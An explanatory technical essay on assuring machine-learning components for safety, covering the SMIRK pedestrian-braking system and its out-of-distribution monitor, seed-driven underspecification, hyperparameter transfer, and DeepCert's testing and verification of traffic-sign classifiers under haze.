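To prevent ghost braking, SMIRK checks each detection with an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. This is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. SMIRK's autoencoder receives the part of the image inside the box that YOLOv5 has drawn, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. It compresses this by about 97%, to 1,024 numbers, and reconstructs the picture from them. If x_j are the n pixel values of the original and x′_j those of the reconstruction, the reconstruction error is

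(1/n) Σ (x_j − x′_j)².

The developers trained the autoencoder on images that nearly all showed pedestrians, so it should rebuild a pedestrian well and a traffic cone badly. SMIRK rejects any detection with a reconstruction error above 0.004. The team chose that threshold so that SMIRK would reject about as many images in the validation data as there were true outliers. Once SMIRK has classed an object as an anomaly, it ignores the object in all later images.

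The autoencoder did not work at close range, where its errors for pedestrians and cylinders overlapped. The errors separated at longer distances. The team attributes the problem to the training images, most of which show people further away. They compared four versions of the check, one active at every distance and the others only beyond 10, 20 or 30 m. The 30 m version separated the objects best but would have left the nearest 30 m of road unchecked, so the team chose the 10 m version, which leaves SMIRK with no OOD check in the last 10 m before a collision.

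### What the verification found

The verification set had 208,884 images, 97% of which contained a pedestrian. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the model's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. A poorly drawn box around a real person therefore counted as a false positive, even though braking would have been right.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With OOD detection |
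|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2. Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| 3. False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| 4. Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, with 330 within 80 m. The developers had set its confidence threshold to meet that limit on their validation data, but the same threshold failed to meet it on new figures and shapes. Adding out-of-distribution (OOD) detection reduced the false positives to 23. It rejected every geometric shape, and the remaining false positives were pedestrians with inaccurate bounding boxes. However, it also increased the number of missed pedestrians within 80 m from 210 to 2,972. The system easily met the position and speed requirements,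 with a largest position error of 12.8 cm and a slowest processing time of 52 milliseconds.

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with OOD detection meets every requirement, but it meets the fourth only under the looser of two limits. The requirement as written allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences. The team tested against 3% instead, and the result was 2.3%. They do not explain the change.

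A smaller inconsistency is in the number of pedestrians missed within 50 m. One table lists 2,972, the same figure as for 80 m, and two others list 2,927. The correct figure is 2,927, because the detector alone missed 165 pedestrians in this range and the autoencoder wrongly rejected another 2,762.

### Who the missed pedestrians were

The verification team also measured recall (here, the share of pedestrians found) on slices, which are subsets of the test data whose examples share a feature.

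| Slice | Recall, detector alone | Recall with OOD detection |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians partly outside the image | 0.840 | 0.781 |
| Male figure | 0.999 | 0.962 |
| Female figure | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Child | 0.939 | 0.936 |

The first row covers what the paper calls occluded pedestrians, meaning people entering or leaving the camera's view. The simulation has no parked cars for anyone to stand behind. The detector alone missed 165 occluded pedestrians, the same number it missed within 50 m. These are almost certainly the same 165 misses, although the paper does not say so. The camera has a 45-degree field of view, so at 50 m its image is about 41 m wide, and a pedestrian near the road can touch the edge of the image only from much closer. All the occluded misses must therefore be within 50 m, and because the totals are equal, there were no other misses in that range. So the detector found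 every pedestrian within 50 m who was fully in view. The people it missed within that distance were at the edge of the image, and some of them were about to step in front of the car.

OOD detection added a different kind of miss. Of the 2,762 pedestrians whom the autoencoder wrongly rejected, 2,546 were images of the verification set's only adult man, a construction worker. His unfamiliar appearance is a more likely cause than gender bias, because he looked unlike anyone in the development data, which contained two men and a woman in ordinary clothes. In the internal tests, OOD detection added only 10 misses for the man, who wore business casual clothes, and 11 for the woman.

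The component probably also misses more than 7% of the construction worker's images within 50 m, which is the limit requirement 2 sets for pedestrians overall. All the wrong rejections happened in this range. The paper does not give the number of images of him there, but every figure performed the same 616 scenarios, so he should account for about a third of the 87,012 pedestrian images, or 29,000. The 2,546 rejections alone are almost 9% of these. The component still passes because requirement 2 covers only the overall miss rate, which is 3.2%. But road workers are part of SMIRK's ODD, and they spend more time standing in roads than most people. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they called the most troublesome slice, and found that the component met them. They did not report the same check for the construction worker.

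### Whether safety belongs to the system

One objection to this counting is that safety belongs to a whole system, so a model cannot be safe or unsafe by itself. The York researchers largely agree. Paterson and colleagues write that safety claims make sense only for a particular system, environment and set of hazards, which is why AMLAS begins with scoping and ends with deployment. They have also published whole-system guidance, SACE, which sits above AMLAS according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *aaip launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that established safety processes remain valid for autonomous systems but need additional methods for machine-learning components.

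SMIRK's system tests partly support the objection. The team divided conditions such as starting position, distance, speed and direction into a few ranges each, which gave 2,430 combinations for pedestrians. They ran 25 of these, chosen so that every pair of ranges occurred in at least one test. SMIRK began braking at the first possible image in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one collision, the pedestrian started 15 m away, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit them at 15.99 m/s. The paper does not explain why full braking had almost no effect in the second or so before that impact. Because braking began as early as possible in both cases, a better model would not have prevented either collision.

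SMIRK also passed 13 tests with geometric shapes and a repeat of all 38 scenarios with slightly altered numbers, without any ghost braking. These results are reassuring because a missed image matters only if it delays the brakes, and scores on single images don't measure that delay.

The system tests, however, did not reveal the problem with the construction worker. He appears in only four of the 25 scenarios, or eight runs with the repeats. If SMIRK failed to brake for him in one encounter out of ten, it would still have a 43% chance of passing all eight runs. Such failures are plausible, because a single wrong rejection makes SMIRK ignore him for the rest of the encounter. The model tests revealed the weakness because they included tens of thousands of images of him. A safety case needs both kinds of test, and here the team should have used the slice results to decide which system tests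 to add.

Borg and colleagues report other limits. Little varies in the simulator except the clouds, and nothing appears on the road unless a script puts it there, so the model encountered very few kinds of object other than pedestrians. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and so does every geometric shape. Their earlier work found that similar tests can give considerably different results in another simulator. They have not analysed which parts of the case would hold for a real car, though they expect the data and deployment stages to change most. They also left out deliberate attacks. Because the industrial partners feared liability, the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, and they accept that this weakens the work.

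### Why the balance is usually fixed in advance

When two objectives conflict, engineers can at least discard the options that are worse on both. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Paterson and colleagues recommend training many models for the stop-sign detector, keeping those that meet all the safety requirements, plotting their missed signs against their false detections, and choosing a Pareto-optimal one. Usually several models are Pareto-optimal, so someone still has to decide how many false detections are worth one missed sign.

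SMIRK with and without OOD detection are two such options, since each is better on one kind of error. On the verification data, OOD detection removed 307 false positives within 80 m and added 2,762 misses, or about nine misses for each false positive removed. On the internal test data, it removed 431 false positives and added only 20 misses. Developers with only the internal results would have thought the choice easy. Neither ratio would hold on a real road, because both depend on how many shapes and construction workers the team put in the data.

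Developers set much of the balance even earlier. Training minimises a single number, so they have to settle any conflict between objectives in the formula for that number or in the choice among the finished models. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes the second route as the normal one, in which teams train several models, score them on several measures and select according to the priorities of those affected. SMIRK's developers ranked versions of the detector by one standard accuracy score. They could have included fairness or performance on particular groups, but preferred a score that was easy to interpret.

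Engineers have good reasons to keep settling such trade-offs during training, although Ashmore and colleagues consider this unfeasible when the environment keeps changing. Hawkins and colleagues note that society often states tolerable risk in qualitative terms and leaves a qualified driver or clinician to interpret it in each situation. When a model takes over the decision, nobody is there to interpret those terms, so the developers have to turn the judgement into numbers beforehand. The evidence also applies only to the settings engineers tested. If SMIRK could raise its rejection threshold whenever the road behind was empty, the verifiers would have to test every threshold it might use, the rule for choosing between them and the sensor that checks the road behind.

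A more ambitious approach is for one trained model to switch smoothly to a new objective without fresh data, but *Open-environment Machine Learning* (2022) says that this has rarely been studied. Engineers can more easily set a rule in advance and let the system apply it as conditions change. SMIRK's 10 m cut-off is a simple example, and switching between models as haze thickens is a more elaborate one. Such rules could also use performance estimates from field data, if the estimates are reliable enough.

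### Monitors that look for different problems

SMIRK's autoencoder is a runtime monitor, a mechanism that checks a component while it operates and can reject its output. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types and applies them to a system that detects runways in images taken during landing. An ODD monitor checks whether the system is operating in its specified conditions. An OOD monitor flags inputs unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor tries to flag inputs on which this particular model will be wrong, whether or not they look unusual.

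SMIRK's construction worker was inside the ODD but unlike the training data, and the detector still found him in 99.9% of images. An OOD monitor that rejects him works as designed but makes the system worse. Dario and colleagues report that being out of distribution is at best a rough proxy for model error, since models can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. They would judge an out-of-model-scope monitor by how well it predicts the model's mistakes, and by that standard most of the autoencoder's 2,762 extra rejections would count against it.

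The three types can also complement each other. SMIRK's team first gave the autoencoder the entire camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, which would take the car outside its ODD, but the background hid the small differences between a pedestrian and a cone. Cropping the image to the detected object fixed this but gave up the detection of nightfall and fog. A system with two monitors could do both, although each monitor would add its own false rejections.

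### Cars that take instructions

Newer driving systems raise the same conflict in another form. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and written instructions, and produces driving actions along with an explanation in words. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents one template for arguing that a system rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones, and applies them to SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator. Both templates are necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but be unusable.

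Yu and colleagues went through nine situations, such as overtaking, turning round and reversing, to find the claims that the templates need. They rated the dangerous outcomes by severity, likelihood and how far someone could control them. For safe instructions, they listed the expected outcomes but didn't rate the risk, because they considered these cases free of hazard. This is true when the car obeys, but wrongly refusing an instruction to stop may be dangerous. SMIRK's team rated both kinds of error their system could make, so they had a basis for setting a stricter limit on one than on the other. Without a rating for wrongful refusals, the designers of an instruction-following car have no comparable basis for deciding how cautious it should be.

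## Equal test scores, different models: the effect of training choices

SMIRK's developers ranked the versions of their pedestrian detector by a single accuracy score, and most teams choose models in a similar way. But models with similar scores often behave differently in use. Two models can have the same score on the ordinary test set and differ widely on unusual inputs, even if their training differed only in the random seed. This makes it hard to know how each training choice changes the finished model (ML04) and to base those choices on the conditions of use (ML03).

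### Settings, seeds and searches

The learning rate is perhaps the most important hyperparameter, or training setting. It controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Other hyperparameters include the batch size, which is the number of examples processed in each step, and weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero.

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, which in training typically sets the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Nobody has a good reason to prefer one seed to another. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tasks and found that none was consistently better.

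Engineers usually search for good hyperparameters automatically, in one of three ways:

- Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each setting. Five values for each of four settings already take 625 training runs.
- Random search draws combinations at random. If only one of two settings matters much, 25 random draws try 25 different values of it, while a five-by-five grid tries only five. Twenty draws have a 64% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations.
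- Model-based search, such as Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results so far. This model predicts the score of untried combinations and how uncertain each prediction is. The search then tries the most promising combination and updates the predictions.

All three look for the best score on whatever data the engineers supply, so the choice of data matters at least as much as the choice of search. Ashmore and colleagues also warn that a tuning strategy may stop being the best one as the model and its data change.

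### Fifty networks with the same score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the seed alone can matter. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the seed. On the ordinary test set, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They also ran stress tests, which measure performance on inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. In one of these, which used pixelated photographs, the average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, 24 times as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 networks would be about half a point apart on the ordinary photographs and 11 points apart on the pixelated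 ones.

The researchers also trained 30 BiT networks, all starting from one network already trained on a much larger image collection. Despite this shared start, models with nearly equal ordinary test scores again performed differently on stress tests.

Two further experiments each trained ten models on medical images, one to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and the other to identify skin conditions. The eye models' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the skin models' scores varied more within some skin types. Some of this extra variation is probably noise, because each subgroup has fewer images than the whole test set. But a clinic using the unfamiliar camera could not tell from the ordinary test score whether its model was one of the better or worse ones for that camera's images.

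D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They found examples of this in language processing, patient records and genomics.

### Why the data do not settle which model results

For example, suppose a model estimates a temperature y from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, using the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If both sensors always showed the correct temperature in the training data, any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. The data and the error measure then give no reason to prefer one pair of weights over another.

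The starting weights determine which model training produces. Because the sensors always agree in the training data, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays the same. A run that starts at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = −0.1 ends at 0.7 and 0.3, while a run that starts at −0.2 and 0.4 ends at 0.2 and 0.8. Both models are perfect on any test in which the sensors work. If the second sensor fails and reads zero when the temperature is 10 degrees, the first model's estimate is 7 degrees and the second's is 2. Collecting more data in which the sensors agree would not help the engineers choose between the models.

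Neural networks have far more parameters than this model and many more ways to fit the same data. Underspecification also differs from the better-known problem of training data that make a misleading feature useful for prediction. Such data tend to produce the same fault in every run, so a developer who finds it in one model can expect it in the next. An underspecified pipeline, by contrast, may produce a good model in one run and a poor one in the next. A vendor that retrains a product with the same code and data therefore cannot assume that the old model's stress-test results apply to the new one.

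### Which data should choose the settings

An obvious response is to tune the model on data that resemble the setting where it will be used. Domain generalisation is harder, because the model trains on data from several settings, or domains, and must perform well in one absent from its training data. By 2020, researchers had proposed many special training algorithms for this, but they had often tuned them in different ways or not said how. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms under three rules for choosing hyperparameters.

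1. **Training-domain validation.** Hold back 20% of the data from each training domain, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
2. **Leave one domain out.** For each combination of settings, train several models, each without one of the training domains, and test each on the domain it missed. Choose the settings with the best average and retrain on all the training domains. This assumes that the new domain is a draw from the same population of domains.
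3. **Test-domain validation.** Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the new domain itself. The authors call this rule an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare algorithms.

The study compared nine algorithms on seven image data sets. It ran a random search of 20 trials for each algorithm and test domain, then repeated the whole process three times, training 45,900 networks in total. One of the algorithms was plain training, which minimises the average loss. Another, IRM, is designed to learn features whose relationship to the correct answer stays the same in every domain.

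| Rule | Plain training, all seven data sets | Plain training, without Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 69.5% | 51.8% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 68.7% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 70.7% | 70.2% |

Under the first rule, the averages of all nine algorithms were within 1.7 points of one another, and none beat plain training by more than 0.2 points. Changing the rule shifted plain training's average by 5.1 points and also changed the ranking. IRM was a point worse than plain training under the first rule and slightly better under the third, so a researcher could have made it look like a failure or a modest success just by choosing the rule.

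However, much of this effect comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial data set of handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the label in a way that changes between domains. Without this data set, changing the rule shifts plain training's score by 2 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst algorithms under the first rule. The choice of tuning data still matters in more realistic cases. On photographs from wildlife cameras in different places, plain training reached 47.2% under the first rule and 52.7% under the third.

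Developers often have no data from the deployment setting to tune on, even though these figures might seem to favour doing so. They cannot collect images from next year's cameras or from a hospital that has yet to buy the product. If labelled data do exist, *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026; first published in 2019) points out that training on them would often help more than using them only to choose settings. Engineers must also know which features of the deployment setting matter before they can decide which data represent it, but that is much of what they hoped to find out.

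*Moment Alignment* (2025) defends the third rule as more realistic, because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a small sample from the new setting. This is a good argument for a hospital, which can draw that sample from its own past records, though it would need a second sample for the final test. A carmaker has a harder task, because its cars will meet conditions that nobody has sampled.

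*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) still follows the 2020 procedure of trying 20 random settings and selecting among them using only the training domains. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested whether withholding entire domains would lead to better choices and found no consistent advantage. One version kept the 16 settings that did best in ordinary validation, then chose the one with the highest average across withheld domains after subtracting the standard deviation, to penalise uneven performance. Results varied substantially between data sets, target domains and seeds. Zaveri does not conclude that selection rules based on withheld domains generally fail, but engineers have little basis for relying on them yet.

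### Seeds in language models

Language models show a similar pattern, at least at sizes small enough to train repeatedly. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Among models of the same size, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was mostly stable, but the models agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If answers are spread evenly over four options, two models with this kappa choose the same one about 62% of the time.

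Two of the ten largest models were outliers in accuracy, and the training loss spiked suddenly in both runs. A reviewer could spot such a run without training any others, but would need the training log because the finished model doesn't show the spikes.

Larger models may be more consistent across random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of models trained with different seeds first diverged during training. They then converged again in larger models, faster as size increased, but never did in smaller ones. Predictions converged less reliably for rare words than for common ones, so models that agree closely on average could still differ on unusual inputs.

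Seeds also matter in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned the same way scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap may come from randomness in how the model generated its answers. A developer who compared two fine-tuning methods with one run of each could easily mistake a gap this large for an effect of the method.

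### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Developers can typically train a frontier model only once at full size, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) notes, so they cannot compare random seeds or search for good settings at that scale. Instead, they tune a small model and use a rule to convert its settings for the large one, a method called hyperparameter transfer.

The best-known rule is Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP. With standard methods, the best learning rate shrinks as a network gets wider (has more units in each layer). To compensate, if the large network is m times as wide as the small one, engineers divide the learning rate for its internal weight matrices by m and rescale the matrices' initial values. A rate of 0.0028 in the small network becomes about 0.00047 in a network six times as wide. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), the method's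 inventors tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model.

Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that under μP the best learning rate settles at a fixed value as width grows, but only for linear networks, which are much simpler than language models. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that in settings such as language models, μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay is mainly what keeps training stable across widths.

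The rule has limits even for its intended purpose. It does not guarantee that the batch size or training length will transfer, and longer runs need lower peak learning rates. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) transferred a learning rate from a small image data set to ImageNet. This worked about as well as a rival method for networks similar in depth to the original small network, but a deeper network fit its training data poorly.

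Hyperparameter transfer makes progress on part of ML04, because engineers can now predict how some settings will affect the training of a model they have not yet built. It does little for ML03, because the rules are designed to achieve low loss on data like the training data, and D'Amour and colleagues showed that models that perform equally well on such data can still behave differently on other data.

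### What engineers can do about it

The simplest remedy is to report results from several seeds, but researchers often don't. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, the share of test inputs for which a verifier can prove that no change below a set size alters the model's answer. None of the papers gave confidence intervals for their improvements, the largest of which was 9.85 percentage points. Le and Cao then trained ten small networks on handwritten digits with different seeds. The networks' accuracy averaged 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, while their certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Some of the spread in robustness may reflect how easy each network was to analyse, because the verifier had only five minutes per input and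 any input without a proof by then counted as a failure.

Testing only a few seeds can also miss a serious problem. If one training run in five goes wrong, three runs have a 51% chance of all going well. The spread in results across seeds also describes the training pipeline, whereas a safety case usually concerns one model. A buyer can use the spread to judge how much to worry about the next retrained version, but somebody still has to test the version in use.

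Engineers could instead train many models and keep the one that does best on a stress test. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a hyperparameter and tunes it on the test results. Their objection is strong when researchers claim that a training method is better, but weaker for a product, because a proof about the chosen model holds however engineers found it. Engineers still need fresh data to see whether the model's advantage extends to other inputs. In the digit experiment, networks that did well on one half of the 100 test images also did well on the other half, with correlations of at least 0.966. For networks trained to detect frost in images of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311. The frost networks differed much less from one another, and with 50 images in each half, chance could easily have changed their ranking.

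Choosing the best candidate also doesn't help if all the candidates lack the needed ability. If the pixelation scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 ResNets would score only about 25%. An engineer who needs a model to handle pixelated images should change the training data or the method before trying more seeds.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, usually by averaging them. If M models make errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average error is

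σ² × (r + (1 − r)/M).

With r = 0.5, ten models reduce the variance by 45%, and adding more models can never reduce it by more than half. Training with different seeds is an easy way to get different models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), changing either the initial parameters or the order of the data gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of language models. But each additional model requires more computation to run. SMIRK had 100 milliseconds per image and needed up to 52, so two copies running one after the other could miss the deadline.

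Averaging the two models would not have corrected the temperature estimate either. With one sensor dead, their average is 4.5 degrees when the right answer is 10. The difference between their estimates is more useful, because it is zero while both sensors work and 5 degrees when one fails. A system could reject the estimate and call for a person when it detects a difference like that. This check fails when all the models make the same mistake, so engineers still have to stress-test the ensemble as a whole.

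## Traffic signs in haze: testing robustness to changes that happen

Most research on the robustness of image classifiers tests them with tiny input changes designed to cause an error. A camera on a car is more likely to encounter haze, glare or a greasy lens, which alter the image far more but are not deliberate. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to measure how much of such a disturbance a classifier can withstand. Colin Paterson and Radu Calinescu, who both worked on *DeepCert*, also wrote the survey with Ashmore. The paper's road-sign experiments are a good example of ML06, the problem of working out from test scores how a model will cope with changes that occur in use. The experiments apply one disturbance at a time, so they leave open ML05, the problem of telling apart disturbances that occur together.

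### Adversarial examples and Lp distance

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Given a network F and an image x, an attacker looks for the nearest image x′ for which F(x′) differs from F(x).

Such images exist partly because many tiny changes can add up. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who changes each number by 0.01, always in the direction that raises the score, raises it by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 3.1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.06. Neural networks are more complicated, but many behave like weighted sums when the changes to the image are small.

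Researchers usually measure the size of a change with one of three Lp distances:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single number.
- L1 is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs.
- L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The choice of distance can affect which of two changes counts as larger. If all 3,072 numbers change by 0.01, L∞ is 0.01, L2 is 0.55 and L1 is 30.7. If only one number changes, by 0.5, all three distances are 0.5.

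Under the standard definition, given in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a network is robust at an image within a distance r if the correct class gets the highest score for every possible image within that distance. This is demanding, since a single misclassified image violates it. It is sensible when small changes to the inputs are meaningful, as in Paterson and colleagues' example of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, whose inputs include speed and course.

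For photographs, some researchers measure average performance instead. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of common disturbances, and its test set covers 15 types at five levels of severity. This test is closer to the conditions a camera works in, but the right weighting for the average depends on where the camera is. Suppose model A is correct on 90% of hazy images and 50% of snowy ones, and model B on 70% and 72%. B has the better simple average, 71% against 70%. In a place with ten hazy days for every snowy one, A would be correct 86% of the time and B only 70%.

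### Haze, contrast and blur as formulas

DeepCert describes each disturbance with a formula and a level, ε, that runs from 0 to 1. Pixel values also run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For haze of colour C, each value x becomes

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

Under white haze (C = 1) at level 0.5, a dark pixel with a value of 0.2 becomes 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, a change of 0.4. In the paper's comparison of two sign classifiers, L∞ changes of 0.002 to 0.010 caused errors, so this moderate haze changes the pixel 40 to 200 times as much. People can still read the sign. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that common corruptions keep an image's true label even when the Lp distance is large.

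Engineers can't cover haze by testing a larger L∞ distance. White haze at level 0.5 changes a black pixel by 0.5, so the test would have to allow a distance of at least 0.5. No classifier can be robust at that distance for both a 30 km/h sign and a 50 km/h sign, because a plain grey image, with every value at 0.5, is within 0.5 of every possible image and would need both labels. Haze moves an image along a single line towards a solid colour, whereas an L∞ limit allows 3,072 numbers to change independently, in combinations that almost never occur on a road.

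The formula for contrast is

x′ = (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), cut off at 0 and 1.

At level 0.5, the pixel at 0.2 becomes 0, a pixel at 0.6 becomes 0.7, and everything above 0.75 becomes 1, so detail disappears from the darkest and brightest parts of the image. For blur, each pixel becomes a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights that follow a bell curve, which widens as the level increases. If the pixel at 0.2 has a weight of 0.25 and all its neighbours are at 0.8, it becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65. A pixel in an evenly coloured area doesn't change. The levels are not comparable between formulas, so a model that withstands haze up to 0.6 and blur up to 0.4 is not necessarily better at handling haze than blur.

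### Six sign classifiers

To find the level at which a model fails on an image, DeepCert first checks that the model classifies the clear image correctly. It then tries level 0.5, followed by 0.75 if the answer is correct or 0.25 if it is wrong. Each test halves the interval, so nine tests narrow it to less than 0.002, the width that Paterson and colleagues set for the traffic signs. Repeating this for every image gives a curve of accuracy against level.

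The researchers trained six models to recognise seven German speed-limit signs and tested them on 4,110 images. Four were simple networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The other two were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

| Type of network | Accuracy on clear images, model A | Accuracy on clear images, model B |
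|---|---|---|
| 1. Small ReLU | 81.6% | 84.7% |
| 2. Large ReLU | 86.8% | 86.6% |
| 3. Convolutional | 98.8% | 98.4% |

Model 3A was the most accurate on clear images, but 3B overtook it above a haze level of about 0.7 and also did better when the contrast changed. Among the simpler networks, 2A was the most accurate on clear images, but its accuracy fell so sharply that others beat it in even a little haze. Model 2B did fairly well in haze but badly when the contrast changed. When the researchers repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, two convolutional networks with clear-image accuracies of 84% and 85% did worse under heavy blur than simple networks that had started at 47% to 53%.

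Paterson and colleagues suggest that a car with a haze sensor could switch models as the haze thickens. With models 3A and 3B, the car would switch when haze makes up about 70% of each pixel's value. In haze that thick, it may be safer to stop relying on the camera.

At haze level 1, every image is a single solid colour, and both convolutional models label that colour as a 50 km/h limit, perhaps because it was the most common sign in the training data. As a result, both seemed almost immune to haze on that sign. Giving every image this label would be correct for 18% of the test set. A car that relied on these models in thick fog could pass a 30 km/h sign at 50 km/h. An accuracy curve for each sign can therefore mislead unless someone also checks how a model labels images with no visible sign.

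### When Lp distance and haze disagree

The paper also compares the two small networks by the smallest L∞ change and the lowest haze level that cause an error. It gives these results for six images:

| Image | L∞, model 1A | L∞, model 1B | Haze, model 1A | Haze, model 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
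| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

On images 4 and 52, model 1B is more robust than model 1A by L∞ distance but less robust to haze. (The paper's text reverses the two models for image 52, which contradicts its table.) The models have equal L∞ values on the other four images, but on one of them, image 114, model 1A withstands twice as much haze.

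The ties are weaker evidence than the reversals. The L∞ results are all 0.002, 0.006 or 0.010, and each step of 0.004 is about one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The search was probably too coarse to separate the models further. The table also covers only six images, selected from 30, so it shows that the two measures can disagree but not how often they do. That is still enough to rule out L∞ robustness as a substitute for a haze test.

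### What a proof adds

Testing an image at one haze level reveals nothing certain about the levels in between. To cover all of them, Paterson and colleagues extended Marabou, a program that takes a network and a list of constraints and searches for numbers that satisfy them all. For haze up to a level p, the constraints are:

1. The outputs are those that the network computes from its inputs.
2. The haze level ε is between 0 and p.
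3. Each input equals (1 − ε) times its original value plus ε times the haze colour.
4. At least one wrong class scores as high as the correct class or higher.

Any solution Marabou finds gives a haze level at which the model misclassifies the image. If Marabou shows that no solution exists, the model classifies that image correctly at every haze level from 0 to p.

The encoding works because the original pixels and the haze colour are fixed, which makes the third constraint linear in ε. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and both cases are linear, so fifty units could produce about 10¹⁵ combinations. Verifiers rule out most of these without checking each one, but exact verification within an Lp distance is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

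The paper encodes only haze in this way. Contrast should be possible too, since its formula equals 0.5 + (x − 0.5)/(1 − ε), which is linear in 1/(1 − ε) apart from the cut-offs. Blur is harder because its weights depend on the blur level through a bell curve.

For the 30 sign images checked on each small network, the proofs and the tests gave the same failure levels. On CIFAR-10, they differed for one photograph of a truck. The model labelled it correctly in very light haze, as a car at haze level 0.0723, correctly again by 0.18, and as a bird at 0.365. Testing found only the failure at 0.365. The model must have been wrong at 0.5 and right at 0.25, so the search never tested below 0.25. Marabou doesn't have this problem because it checks the whole range from 0 to 0.25, and any failure in that range fails the check.

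Testing at intervals of 0.05 would also have found the early failure with less effort, because the model was still wrong at 0.1 and 0.15. A proof is worth the extra effort when a failure might occupy a much narrower band, or when someone has to show that no such band exists.

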